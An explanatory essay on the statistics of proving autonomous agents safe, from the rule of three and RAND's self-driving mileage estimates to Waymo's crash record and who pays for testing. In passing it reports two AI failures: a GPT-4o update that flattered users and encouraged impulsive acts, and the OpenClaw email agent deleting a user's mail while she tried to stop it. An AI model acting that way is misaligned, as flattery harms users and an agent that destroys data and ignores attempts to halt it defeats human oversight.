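# How many real-world trials autonomous agents need before safe deployment, and who pays for them

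## What a run of safe trials can prove

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that carries out a task in the world without a person approving each step. Examples include driverless cars and some warehouse robots, prescribing systems and programs that sort a company's email. Before an agent goes into general use, someone has to decide that it is safe enough. Much of the evidence for that decision comes from running the agent and counting what goes wrong, which takes time and money and occasionally injures someone.

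Suppose an email agent has done 1,000 tasks for a company, and nobody has found any harm, such as a deleted contract or a private file sent to a stranger. The company now wants it to do a million. Are 1,000 tasks with no known harm enough evidence to allow that?

A *trial* is one unit of observed operation that could reveal a failure. Here the unit is a task, but for other agents it might be a mile, an hour or a patient. A *real-world trial* takes place where the agent is actually used, so a failure can harm someone. In a *supervised trial*, a person watches and can step in. The *failure rate* is the number of harmful events per unit of operation. It means little without a *benchmark rate* to compare it with, usually the failure rate of people doing the same work. If human clerks do serious damage once in 10,000 emails, the company wants to know whether the agent's rate is below 1 in 10,000.

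### The rule of three

Call the agent's true failure rate p. Nobody knows it. The chance that a single task goes well is 1 − p, and if the tasks have no influence on one another, the chance that n in a row go well is (1 − p)^n. An agent that fails once in 100 tasks would get through 1,000 of them cleanly about once in 23,000 attempts, so the company can forget about a rate that bad. An agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks would manage it 37% of the time, which is no surprise at all. Statisticians conventionally draw the line where a clean run has a 5% chance:

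(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so n × p ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

After n independent trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is called the *rule of three*. The statistician James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand brought it to doctors' attention in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons who were reporting keyhole operations without a death to use it. They examined published series of operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a damaged blood vessel. Depending on the series, the data were still consistent with such an injury in as many as 0.4% or 12% of operations.

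For the email agent, the limit is 3 harms in 1,000 tasks. Over a million tasks, an agent just under that limit would cause about 3,000 harms, compared with 100 for the clerks it replaces. The company's test therefore does not rule out that the agent causes harm about thirty times as often as the clerks.

"95% confidence" means that an agent with a failure rate of 3 in 1,000 or more would complete 1,000 tasks without a failure at most about 5% of the time. It does not mean that the agent has a 95% chance of being safe. The 5% is a convention, and choosing a different level changes the price of the test a lot. Kalra and Paddock (2016) note in *Driving to Safety* that car makers sometimes accept 50% confidence for vehicle components.

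| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials, 50% confidence | Clean trials, 95% confidence | Clean trials, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 70 | 300 | 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 700 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 70,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 |

In each column, the number of trials grows as 1/p, so ruling out a harm that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many trials. The bottom row corresponds to a real requirement. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that configure computer networks, puts the tolerable chance of damaging an existing service at around 1 in 100,000 per run, and showing that an agent meets this limit takes 300,000 runs without such damage. For fatal car crashes, the same calculation gives hundreds of millions of miles.

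### When something does go wrong

All of these figures are minimums, because they assume no failures. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates how many test runs are needed to show, at 90% confidence, that a simulated robot fails in fewer than 5% of runs. The answer is 45 if none fail and 77 if one does, even though one failure in 77 is a rate of only 1.3%. At 95% confidence, one failure raises the 3 in the rule of three to roughly 4.7.

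If a developer repeats a test until the agent passes and reports only that run, the evidence for safety is much weaker than the 3/n bound implies. An agent with a true failure rate of 3 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of finishing any one test of 1,000 tasks without a failure, but after 14 attempts it is more likely than not to have done so at least once.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, offer a way to check the results continually without invalidating them. Because developers can repair the failures they have seen, they focus on the chance that the next session brings a new kind of failure. An imaginary gambler keeps betting, session after session, that this chance is below some threshold, at odds that give him no expected profit while he is wrong. Once he has multiplied his stake twentyfold, the developer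 can stop testing with 95% confidence that the chance is below the threshold. On records of real coding sessions, which contained 538 kinds of failure, the developer needed 3,045 sessions on average to get the chance of a new kind below 10%. By the rule of three, 30 sessions with no new kind of failure would have been enough for that threshold, but the actual sessions kept turning up new ones.

Strict tests also reject good agents. A test that allows no failures has low *statistical power*, which is the chance that a test of a given size detects a difference that exists. If the benchmark is 1 failure in 1,000 tasks, an agent twice as safe, with 1 failure in 2,000, would complete the required 3,000 tasks without a failure only about 22% of the time. A fairer test has to run longer and tolerate a few failures.

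### A worst case, which people mistake for an estimate

The limit of 3/n is the worst rate that fits the data reasonably well, and the true rate may be far lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) compares two dyes that radiologists give patients before a scan. The old dye causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. The new dye is given to 167 patients, and none of them reacts. The rule of three limits the new dye's risk to 1.8%, twelve times the old dye's. That figure would be an absurd estimate of the new dye's actual risk, but the trial is still weak evidence of safety, because the old dye would have a 78% chance of causing no serious reactions in 167 patients.

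They start instead with a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what people believed before seeing the data. They centre it on the old dye's risk and allow a 5% chance that the new dye is more than five times worse. The 167 clean patients then lower the expected risk to 0.022%, with a 95% limit of 0.11%. In another of their examples, the supposedly conservative rule-of-three limit made a danger look smaller. One author's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare disorder, on a test that had previously given about 13,000 correct negative results. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8% if the limit was used as the test's false-positive rate, but 5.3% with their own estimate of that rate.

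This seems right for choosing between two similar dyes. It is harder to recommend for a new kind of autonomous agent, which may have no close predecessor and whose developer may propose the prior. When the data contain no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior, as Winkler and colleagues themselves show. The rule of three is cruder, but an outsider who distrusts the developer can still check it. Drug regulators rely on it for side effects that nobody saw during a drug's trials, although *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that it can make such an effect look more common than it is.

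A count of zero also depends on how thoroughly anyone checked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who pool medical studies, tells them to consider how thoroughly a trial looked for harm before they accept that there was none. If the company's checks catch only half of the email agent's mistakes, 1,000 tasks with no detected mistakes limit the true rate to 6 in 1,000 rather than 3. Automatic checkers are a weak point. *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a survey by Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) of programs that control robots and other equipment, cites a comparison of thirteen AI detectors that judged whether a robot had handled an object correctly. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where random guessing scores 0.5.

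### Three assumptions

The rule of three holds only if the trials are independent, the agent does not change, and the test setting matches the setting of use. Each of these conditions can fail in ordinary circumstances.

Trials are independent if the outcome of one does not change the odds in another. On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, where Alphabet's driverless taxi company, Waymo, operates. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for remote confirmation first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. That would be an impressive record if the crossings had been independent, but so many requests arrived that a backlog formed, and cars sat waiting in streets that were already jammed. The Voice of San Francisco reports 1,593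 stoppages among just over 800 cars that entered the blackout area. The procedure had worked in smaller outages but failed when many cars needed help at once, a problem that could not have appeared in trials of a single car, however many crossings it made.

The email agent has the same problem because copies of one program share its faults. One odd message format could make every copy fail on the same morning. Buying a second program from another supplier helps less than one might hope. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes an experiment by the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which separately written versions of a program failed in correlated ways.

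The assumption that the agent stays the same is hard to apply to software, because developers revise it constantly. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version began flattering users, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes that had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem together. The update had done well in the company's standard tests, and a small group of users had liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway and began withdrawing it within days. Safe use of earlier versions had not shown that the new one was safe. Strictly speaking, every revision resets n to zero. OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", but in practice testers carry over some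 old evidence when a change looks minor.

The third condition is the *transfer assumption*, that results from one setting or software version hold in another. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, tested an email agent called OpenClaw for weeks in a test inbox before letting it into her real one. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the agent then deleted her mail while she tried to stop it, and that she finally had to run to the computer. In an explanation reproduced by the blogger Simon Willison, Yue said that her real inbox was far bigger and that its size triggered "compaction", in which the agent condenses its record of the work so far. She said her instruction to wait for approval was lost in the process. More weeks of testing in the small inbox would not have prevented this.

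Testers can correct for a mismatch they know about. Li, Hays and colleagues count a kind of task five times as much if it is five times as common in real use as in the test. But the tester must know the proportions and have thought of inbox size as a factor.

### What a trial costs, and who pays

Equipment is the easiest cost to see. Running a coding agent once through a standard set of test problems costs from several hundred dollars to more than $2,200, according to *EarlyEval* (2026), and developers do this many times. Physical tasks also require robots or heavy simulation. Li, Luo and colleagues describe a system that writes training environments for robots. A full run costs about $15 in language-model fees, but it also occupies eight graphics processors for about 24 hours, because the system has to train a robot's control program in each environment to judge whether the environment is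 good.

Trials also need human supervisors. If a supervisor steps in to prevent a harm, someone has to work out whether the agent would have caused it, or the trial has no clear result. Developers can replace some of this labour with equipment. When Li, Hays and colleagues used a cheap automatic judge for most of the checking, the number of sessions that needed a reliable verdict fell from 3,045 to 896, but the total number of sessions rose to 8,943.

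Testing also delays deployment, and in the meantime the developer earns nothing from the agent and its customers go without it. If the agent is safer than people, waiting also prolongs the harm that people do, as Kalra and Paddock point out for cars. Finally, real-world trials can themselves harm anyone nearby.

The developer usually pays for the machines and the supervisors' wages. Customers bear some of the burden when testing continues after the sale, as when Yue supervised her own agent and lost her own mail. An insurer may cover a claim, but it recovers the money through premiums, so policyholders share the loss. Bystanders and taxpayers can also bear losses they never agreed to. During the San Francisco blackout, stalled Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, according to the county's transportation authority, SFCTA. People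 had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and the city's first responders moved at least two of the cars. City officials told a hearing the following March that removing the cars was not their job, and Waymo's representatives acknowledged the point.

Economists call this an *external cost*: harm or risk that falls on people who are neither the developer nor the customer. Local News Matters described the blackout as research and development that San Franciscans had provided to Waymo, and said nobody can quantify its value. It also found the cost of help from police and firefighters hard to determine. A developer that doesn't bear these costs has less reason to pay for the trials that would have exposed the problem. Kalra and Paddock suggest pilot schemes in which developers, insurers, the government and consumers share the liability, though a pedestrian who never rides in the cars would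 still carry some of the risk.

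## The 2016 calculation of test miles for self-driving cars

Between 2009 and 2015, Google's self-driving cars covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, with trained operators ready to take over. The cars had 11 crashes, two of which injured someone. Researchers who compared this record with human driving thought the cars might have fewer minor crashes, but the distance was too short to conclude anything about injuries or deaths. Kalra and Paddock, of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how many miles would have been enough.

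The 2016 calculation used US crash rates from 2013 as its benchmark. Crashes that year killed 32,719 people over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 people per 100 million miles. There were also 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

### From 275 million miles to 11 billion

The cheapest test is a run without a single death. If F is the death rate per mile to rule out and C is the confidence required, the distance is

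n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

which is the exact form of the rule of three. With C = 0.95 and F = 1.09 per 100 million, n is 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock imagined a fleet of 100 cars, larger than any they knew of, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. It would cover 21.9 million miles a year and need 12.5 years.

Like any test that allows no failures, this one has low power. A car 20% safer than human drivers would pass only about 9% of the time. The required test distance grows quickly once the test allows some deaths.

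A regulator might want to know the car's death rate to within 20%. Chance makes a count of x deaths vary by roughly √x, so the 95% margin of error is 1.96√x, or 1.96/√x as a fraction of the count. Setting that fraction to 0.2 gives x = (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human death rate, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that count, which would take 400 years. A safer car would take even longer to measure because it would have to drive more miles to reach 96 deaths.

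More often the regulator wants to know whether the car is better than people. Write λ₀ for the human death rate and λ₁ for the car's. The car passes if the upper limit of its estimated rate is below λ₀, and the distance is

n = λ₁ × (1.645 / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

For a car that is 20% safer, this comes to 5 billion miles. Over that distance human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the car about 43. But 43 is roughly the most deaths the car can cause and still pass, so a fleet that really is 20% safer would pass only about half the time, which means the test has 50% power. To raise the power to 80%, Kalra and Paddock replace 1.645 with 1.645 + 0.842. This raises the distance to 11 billion miles and the time to 518 years, and about 99 people would die during the test.

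The formula divides by the square of the difference between the car's death rate and the human rate, so halving the car's advantage roughly quadruples the miles required. It gives 51 billion miles for a car that is 10% safer than human drivers. For a car that is 5% safer, Kalra and Paddock calculate 215 billion miles, which would take nearly 10,000 years to drive, a requirement they call "almost ludicrous". Even a car with half the human death rate would need more than a billion miles.

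| What the test has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if no failures occur | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate 20% below the human rate, with 80% power | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

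All the figures assume 95% confidence and the 100-car fleet. Waymo's driverless cars have since driven 271 million miles. According to this table, that is enough to detect a 20% reduction in injuries but not in deaths.

The table also treats the human rate as fixed and known, but it is neither. The death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. By 2024 it was 1.20, according to Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*. That increase reduces the required test distance from 275 million miles to 250 million. The 2013 rate includes motorcycles, whose death rate is about twenty times the average, and excluding them would lower the benchmark and lengthen the test. Many injuries and crashes also go unreported. Kalra and Paddock point out that properly accounting for this uncertainty would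 require more miles.

The test would be shorter if a regulator only required it to show that the car is at most slightly worse than human drivers. If the regulator accepts a car up to 10% worse, and the car is in fact 20% safer, the formula gives about 5 billion miles instead of 11 billion. The imaginary fleet would still need 230 years to drive that far.

### An older argument about aircraft software

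Engineers had faced this problem decades earlier. Aircraft makers often require a computer system to have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or one failure in about 10 billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated that a tester running one copy of such a system would wait over a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the wait would be 114 years, and they thought tests could rarely last more than ten. Cars are much easier to test because fatal crashes are more frequent. At 25 miles per hour, human driving results in one death every 3.7 million hours, about 2,700 times the failure rate aircraft makers allow.

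Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two shortcuts. One was to extrapolate from how much a program improves as programmers repair each failure and test again. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the aircraft standard after 23 repairs. But by then the remaining bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd would take 340,000 years.

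The other shortcut is to run the tests faster than real time. For a slow system that receives one input a minute, testing at a thousand times normal speed would cut the wait for the last bug to 42 years. A flight-control computer receives ten or more inputs a second and typically uses its full capacity to handle them, so testers have little room to speed it up.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the limits of a clean record in a particularly simple form. Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it. The chance that it runs for a further t hours without failing is

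t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t = t₀, this probability is one half, so a clean record gives only even odds of another clean period of the same length. For cars, 275 million miles without a death would give even odds of no deaths in the next 275 million.

A developer's past successes can help make up the shortfall, but Littlewood and Strigini found that combining such a record with a long clean test does not raise confidence dramatically. If a company's method has produced n good systems in n attempts, and there is no other reason to trust it, the chance that the next system is good is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the eleventh system still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the industrial standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for its most critical systems, while stating that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high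 reliability.

### Counting milder events

Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a test based on injuries needs about a seventieth of the miles. But a lower injury rate may not mean a lower death rate, because the ratio of injuries to deaths comes from human drivers and software may fail differently. A car might have an excellent injury record for a long time because it brakes quickly and avoids hundreds of low-speed collisions, even though once in a long while it will drive at full speed into an object it has misidentified.

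Developers can also count *disengagements*, which are even more common and occur when control passes from the software to the human operator. California requires companies that test on its roads to report these every year. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) analysed 528 disengagements that Waymo had reported over 51 months. They estimated that by the end of the period the cars had an even chance of going 7,000 to 8,000 miles before the next disengagement, but they could not make a comparable estimate for deaths.

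Disengagements are a poor guide to safety. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) point out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that a company can lower its count by choosing quiet roads. They also doubt that near misses predict accidents in the rare, difficult situations that matter most. As the software improves, the operator may also come to trust it and become slower to step in, so disengagements can fall while the danger stays the same. Zhao and colleagues warn that judging companies on this number gives them a reason to lower it without making the car safer.

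They also caution about extrapolating any such trend. Even if a forecast has been accurate for years, the developer needs to know how the car performs after the latest software change. If that change has made the car much worse, the forecast will not reflect it until something goes wrong.

### Counting evidence from before the road test

Kalra and Paddock's formulas leave out whatever engineers know about a car before it goes on the road. Zhao and colleagues developed a Bayesian method that uses this knowledge without requiring a complete prior distribution. In their example, the goal is a car 100 times safer than human drivers, and simulations and design checks have made an assessor 90% confident that the car meets it. The assessor has no particular view of how dangerous the car is if it misses the goal, so the method assumes the worst case, which is the death rate that leaves the assessor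 least confident after the test. For a test without deaths, this rate is just above the human one, because a worse car would probably have had a fatal crash sooner.

The calculation is easiest to follow in odds. At the start, the odds that the car meets its goal are 9 to 1. The assessor wants 95% confidence, which means odds of 19 to 1, so the road test has to multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1. A clean run is likelier for the good car than for the bad one, and after n miles without a death the odds have grown by a factor of

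e^(n × (λ₀ − ε))

where λ₀ is the human death rate and ε is the goal, a hundredth of it. The factor reaches 2.1 after 69 million miles, a quarter of the distance that Kalra and Paddock require.

The saving comes entirely from what the assessor believed beforehand. An assessor who began with 10% confidence would have to multiply the odds by 171, which would take 476 million miles. One who began with even odds would need 273 million miles, almost exactly the 2016 figure.

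By the formula of Zhao and colleagues, a single death during the test raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. An assessor who is confident that the car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers may be confident in a car that is almost perfect, and such a car would almost never kill anyone. In the worst case, a death is therefore strong evidence against the car's safety, and the car must drive many more miles without another death to restore the assessor's confidence.

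Zhao and colleagues suggest that 90% confidence could come from a simple backup system that brings the car to a safe stop and doesn't depend on machine learning, so engineers can verify it by conventional means. They describe the general problem of justifying such strong beliefs as unsolved, and in this case about 200 million miles of testing depend on the answer.

Morton, Wheeler and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems*, describe belief about the rate of harmful events with a gamma distribution with parameters α and β. After n tests with k harmful events, the parameters become α + k and β + n, so the prior works like a record of α events in β tests that the developer never had to run. Their hypothetical manufacturer decides every quarter how many tests to run. It gains if the evidence of safety becomes strong enough for release,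 and loses something for every harmful event. When only one quarter is left, the largest number of tests it should run is proportional to N/K, where N is the number of tests so far and K the number of harmful events. A manufacturer with a bad record may do best to stop testing, since further trials would probably only add more harmful events.

### Simulating the dangerous moments

Most miles driven are uneventful. A test that skips them has better *sample efficiency*, meaning it reveals more about safety per trial. Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously close once every 10,000 miles, and a self-driving car can kill someone only by mishandling one of these cut-ins. To keep deaths below 1 in 100 million miles, the car must mishandle fewer than 1 in 10,000 cut-ins. By the rule of three, 30,000 simulated cut-ins without a death would establish this with 95% confidence. Gathering the same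 evidence on the road would take 300 million miles.

Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained simulated drivers to choose the moments when a dangerous manoeuvre was most likely to reveal a weakness. They then weighted the resulting crashes by how often real drivers behave that way. This made their evaluations between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster. In a separate Waymo study, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues instead used reconstructions of real fatal collisions to compare the company's software with a model of an unimpaired, attentive human driver. That is a demanding comparison, but it covers only the kinds of crash that people already have, and software might introduce others.

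Simulation reduces the test miles needed for statistical evidence if it represents the world correctly. In the example, the tester must know how often drivers cut in and be right that nothing else kills people. Simulated drivers must also react to the car as real ones would. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that checking a simulator is as hard as checking the car. A simulator that predicts one version of the software perfectly may still be wrong about the next. In very rare cases, the new version might make an odd movement that confuses other drivers and causes a crash. The simulator could miss this because the old version never made that movement, so nobody modelled how people respond to it.

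The three worked at Mobileye, which supplies driving technology to car makers, and they were promoting an alternative. They aim for a thousandfold improvement on human drivers, and estimate that confirming it on the road would take 30 billion miles, repeated after every change to the planning software. Instead, they propose formal driving rules that provably prevent the car from causing an accident, as long as it perceives its surroundings correctly. They would check perception on about 100,000 hours of recorded driving, relying on separate sensing systems that back each other up.

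Splitting the problem this way saves a great deal of testing, but only if the sensing systems fail independently. Two systems that each miss a danger once in 30,000 hours would miss one together about once in a billion hours if their failures were unrelated. Butler and Finelli had already objected that no feasible experiment can confirm independence at such low rates. Littlewood and Strigini explain that independence is unlikely because some inputs are harder than others, so a situation that defeats one system is more likely to defeat the other. On the road, low sun or heavy rain might be such a situation.

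Each of these methods replaces test miles with an assumption, and that assumption is hardest to check for the rare events that made the miles unaffordable. I still expect a sensible developer to use all of the methods, because they find faults cheaply.

### What waiting costs

Someone has to decide when the cars may go on sale, even if the evidence is incomplete. In 2017 Kalra and another RAND researcher, David Groves, compared possible rules in *The Enemy of Good*. One rule allows sales once the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver, while the others require them to be 75% or 90% safer.

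The comparison uses a simple model. For each year, it multiplies the miles people drive by their death rate per mile, does the same for autonomous cars, and compares total deaths with those in a future without autonomous cars. The user chooses how quickly people adopt the cars, how safe the cars are at first and later, how much travel grows, and whether older cars can be upgraded. Kalra and Groves (2017) stress in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that the model does not predict any of these inputs.

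*Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios that RAND examined. In one, cars that are 10% safer than people go on sale in 2020. They become 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of US driving after 40 years. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the other, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which go on sale in 2040. Buyers trust them more, so they account for 80% of driving after 30 years, but by 2070 they have saved 580,000 lives. Across all the scenarios, early release usually saved more lives in the short term, and waiting never saved more in the long term.

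A rough version of the model shows where these lives come from. Suppose that 40,000 people a year would die without autonomous cars, and that adoption and safety both improve in a straight line. Early release then saves about 850,000 lives by 2070, compared with about 450,000 for waiting. The totals are lower than RAND's, partly because travel does not grow in this version, but the ratio is nearly the same. Only about 60,000 of the 850,000 lives are saved by 2035, while the cars are still improving, so the initial 10% advantage contributes very little. Early release saves more lives because excellent autonomous cars are already doing 40% of the driving by 2040, when the cautious rule would first allow a sale.

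### Do the cars need customers in order to improve?

This result depends on the assumption that selling the cars makes them safer sooner. According to RAND, the cars' software learns largely from experience on the road, and small test fleets gather experience slowly. If the cars could improve just as quickly without being sold, waiting would cause far fewer extra deaths. In the rough version, if the cars become 90% safer by 2025 whatever the regulator does, and the cautious rule releases them then, both rules save about 880,000 lives. *The Enemy of Good* similarly finds that deaths are comparable if the cars improve rapidly without wide deployment, a condition Kalra and Groves considered implausible.

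Littlewood and Strigini offer some indirect evidence on this claim from a military-style command and control program. As programmers found and fixed its faults, the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, while the average time between failures rose less than fourfold, or roughly as the square root of the testing time. Programmers find the most frequent faults first, and each later one takes longer to find. If cars followed the same pattern, they would need about 80 times as much experience to go from 10% to 90% safer than people, a ninefold drop in the death rate. It would be hard to get that much experience from a small test fleet. But this is one old program, and developers of cars can also learn from simulations and recorded drives. Repairs can also introduce new faults, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no good way to model this.

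Airbags are a more concrete precedent. Early designs endangered some of the people they were meant to protect, and manufacturers corrected them after they were on the road. Scanlon and colleagues cite estimates that airbags caused 320 deaths up to 2009 and that frontal airbags saved 50,457 lives in the United States between 1975 and 2017. They also observe that fundamental improvements tend to slow once a safety technology is deployed, which is harder to reconcile with RAND's assumption.

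RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a company developing autonomous vehicles. RAND said that neither he nor the companies he had worked for influenced the research.

### Releasing a car whose safety nobody can measure

No regulator could apply a rule that admits cars once they are 10% safer. By Kalra and Paddock's own method, confirming a 10% advantage in deaths takes 51 billion miles, or about 2,300 years with their fleet. Kalra acknowledged this problem in RAND's article and asked how anyone could know that the cars had reached a given level of safety "before they're widely used".

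The model is not very sensitive to how safe the cars are at the start. If the cars in the rough version start out 20% more dangerous than human drivers instead of 10% safer, but still become 90% safer by 2035, the lives saved by 2070 fall by only about 1%, because few of the cars are on the road while they are still dangerous. Whether they improve matters much more. If they stayed 20% more dangerous than human drivers and spread anyway, they would cause nearly 200,000 extra deaths by 2070.

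Mass deployment would at least reveal this fairly soon. A fiftieth of US driving is 60 billion miles a year, more than the distance needed to confirm a 10% advantage. So a test that can't be done before release could be completed about a year after the cars reach that share of traffic, if the developer doesn't change the software substantially in the meantime. If the cars turned out to be 20% worse than human drivers, about 130 more people would have died during that year, some of them outside the cars.

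Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* relays an objection that compares self-driving cars to a new cancer drug: people die of cancer during the drug's trial, but this is not normally accepted as a reason to skip the trial. The comparison is good up to a point, but drug trials end within a few years, and a trial to establish the death rate of a slightly safer car would take longer than the lifetime of anyone involved.

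Public reaction could also undo the benefits of an early release. Kalra warned that a backlash after one crash, even by a relatively safe car, might halt the whole industry and lead to the greatest loss of life in the long run. She thought the right safety threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than the average human driver and nearly perfect.

Developers have since taken a middle course between the two scenarios. Scanlon and colleagues note that driverless vehicles have mainly entered service in commercial fleets, carrying passengers or goods within limited areas, whereas RAND imagined consumers buying the cars in 2020. A company that runs its own fleet can collect miles on paid trips, restrict where the cars go, and withdraw them all if something goes wrong.

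## Waymo: what 271 million driverless miles have shown

Waymo grew out of Google's self-driving car project. For more than a decade, nearly all its testing was supervised, and by early 2020 its cars had covered about 20 million miles on public roads. That year it opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix. It added San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a small scale, Austin in 2024.

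Waymo's first driverless miles were too few to prove much. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) cites company figures of 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020, 70,000 in San Francisco in 2022 and 140,000 in Los Angeles in 2023. Even if the Phoenix cars had no crashes that year, the rule of three would show only that their crash rate was below about 1 in 25,000 miles, with 95% confidence. The average American driver is in a reported crash about once in 300,000 miles.

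Waymo therefore could not have used its driverless record to justify the launch. The company relies on a *safety case*, a structured written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to Waymo, each new version has to meet acceptance criteria that cover the vehicle, its driving and the operations around it. The crash record is used later to check whether that process works.

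Waymo's driverless total then rose from about 50 million miles at the end of 2024 to 171 million a year later and 271.3 million by June 2026. Waymo (2026) reports a pace of more than 4 million miles a week, over nine times what Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars would cover.

| Area | Driverless service began | Miles through December 2025 | Miles through June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
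| Phoenix | 2020 | 68.6 million | 92.1 million |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 2022 | 53.5 million | 82.4 million |
| Los Angeles | 2023 | 37.9 million | 67.1 million |
| Austin | 2024 | 10.7 million | 21.1 million |
| Atlanta | 2025 | not included | 8.6 million |

### The crash record

Over those 271.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. Human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 58.

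| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 |

Chance cannot explain a difference this large. With three failures, the 3 in the rule of three becomes about 7.8, so Waymo's rate of serious crashes is below about 13% of the benchmark with 95% confidence. Even if the benchmark were twice as high as it should be, the limit would be 27% of the corrected benchmark.

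The improvement is greatest at intersections, where the cars had 15 injury crashes instead of an expected 404. Rear-end collisions fell much less, from an expected 169 to 88, and now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

Some of the single-city figures are weaker than they look. In Los Angeles, the cars had no serious crashes where human drivers would have had about ten, which is strong evidence of a reduction. Waymo lists a 100% reduction for Atlanta, where the cars also had none, but human drivers would have had only about two there, and about 15% of the time they would have had none.

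### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo divides the number of crashes in state police records by the miles people drive in the same counties. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways.

It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A company that operates only one of the two cars would record the second rate. For the United States in 2022, counting vehicles raises the human rate from 1.9 to 3.3 per million miles. Comparing Waymo's rate with the lower number would make its cars look nearly twice as bad as they are compared with human drivers.

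The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates that people do not report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes by nearly half. This adjustment is uncertain because reporting may differ between cities. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags.

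The correction for location matters more. Dense districts have more crashes per mile, so Waymo weights the human crash rate by where its own cars drive. If people crash six times per million miles downtown and twice in the suburbs, and Waymo's cars do three-quarters of their driving downtown, the benchmark is five. For injury crashes, the human benchmark is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, while Waymo's own rates are 0.67 and 0.86. Most of the difference between its 90% reduction in San Francisco and its 65% reduction in Los Angeles therefore comes from the higher human benchmark in San Francisco.

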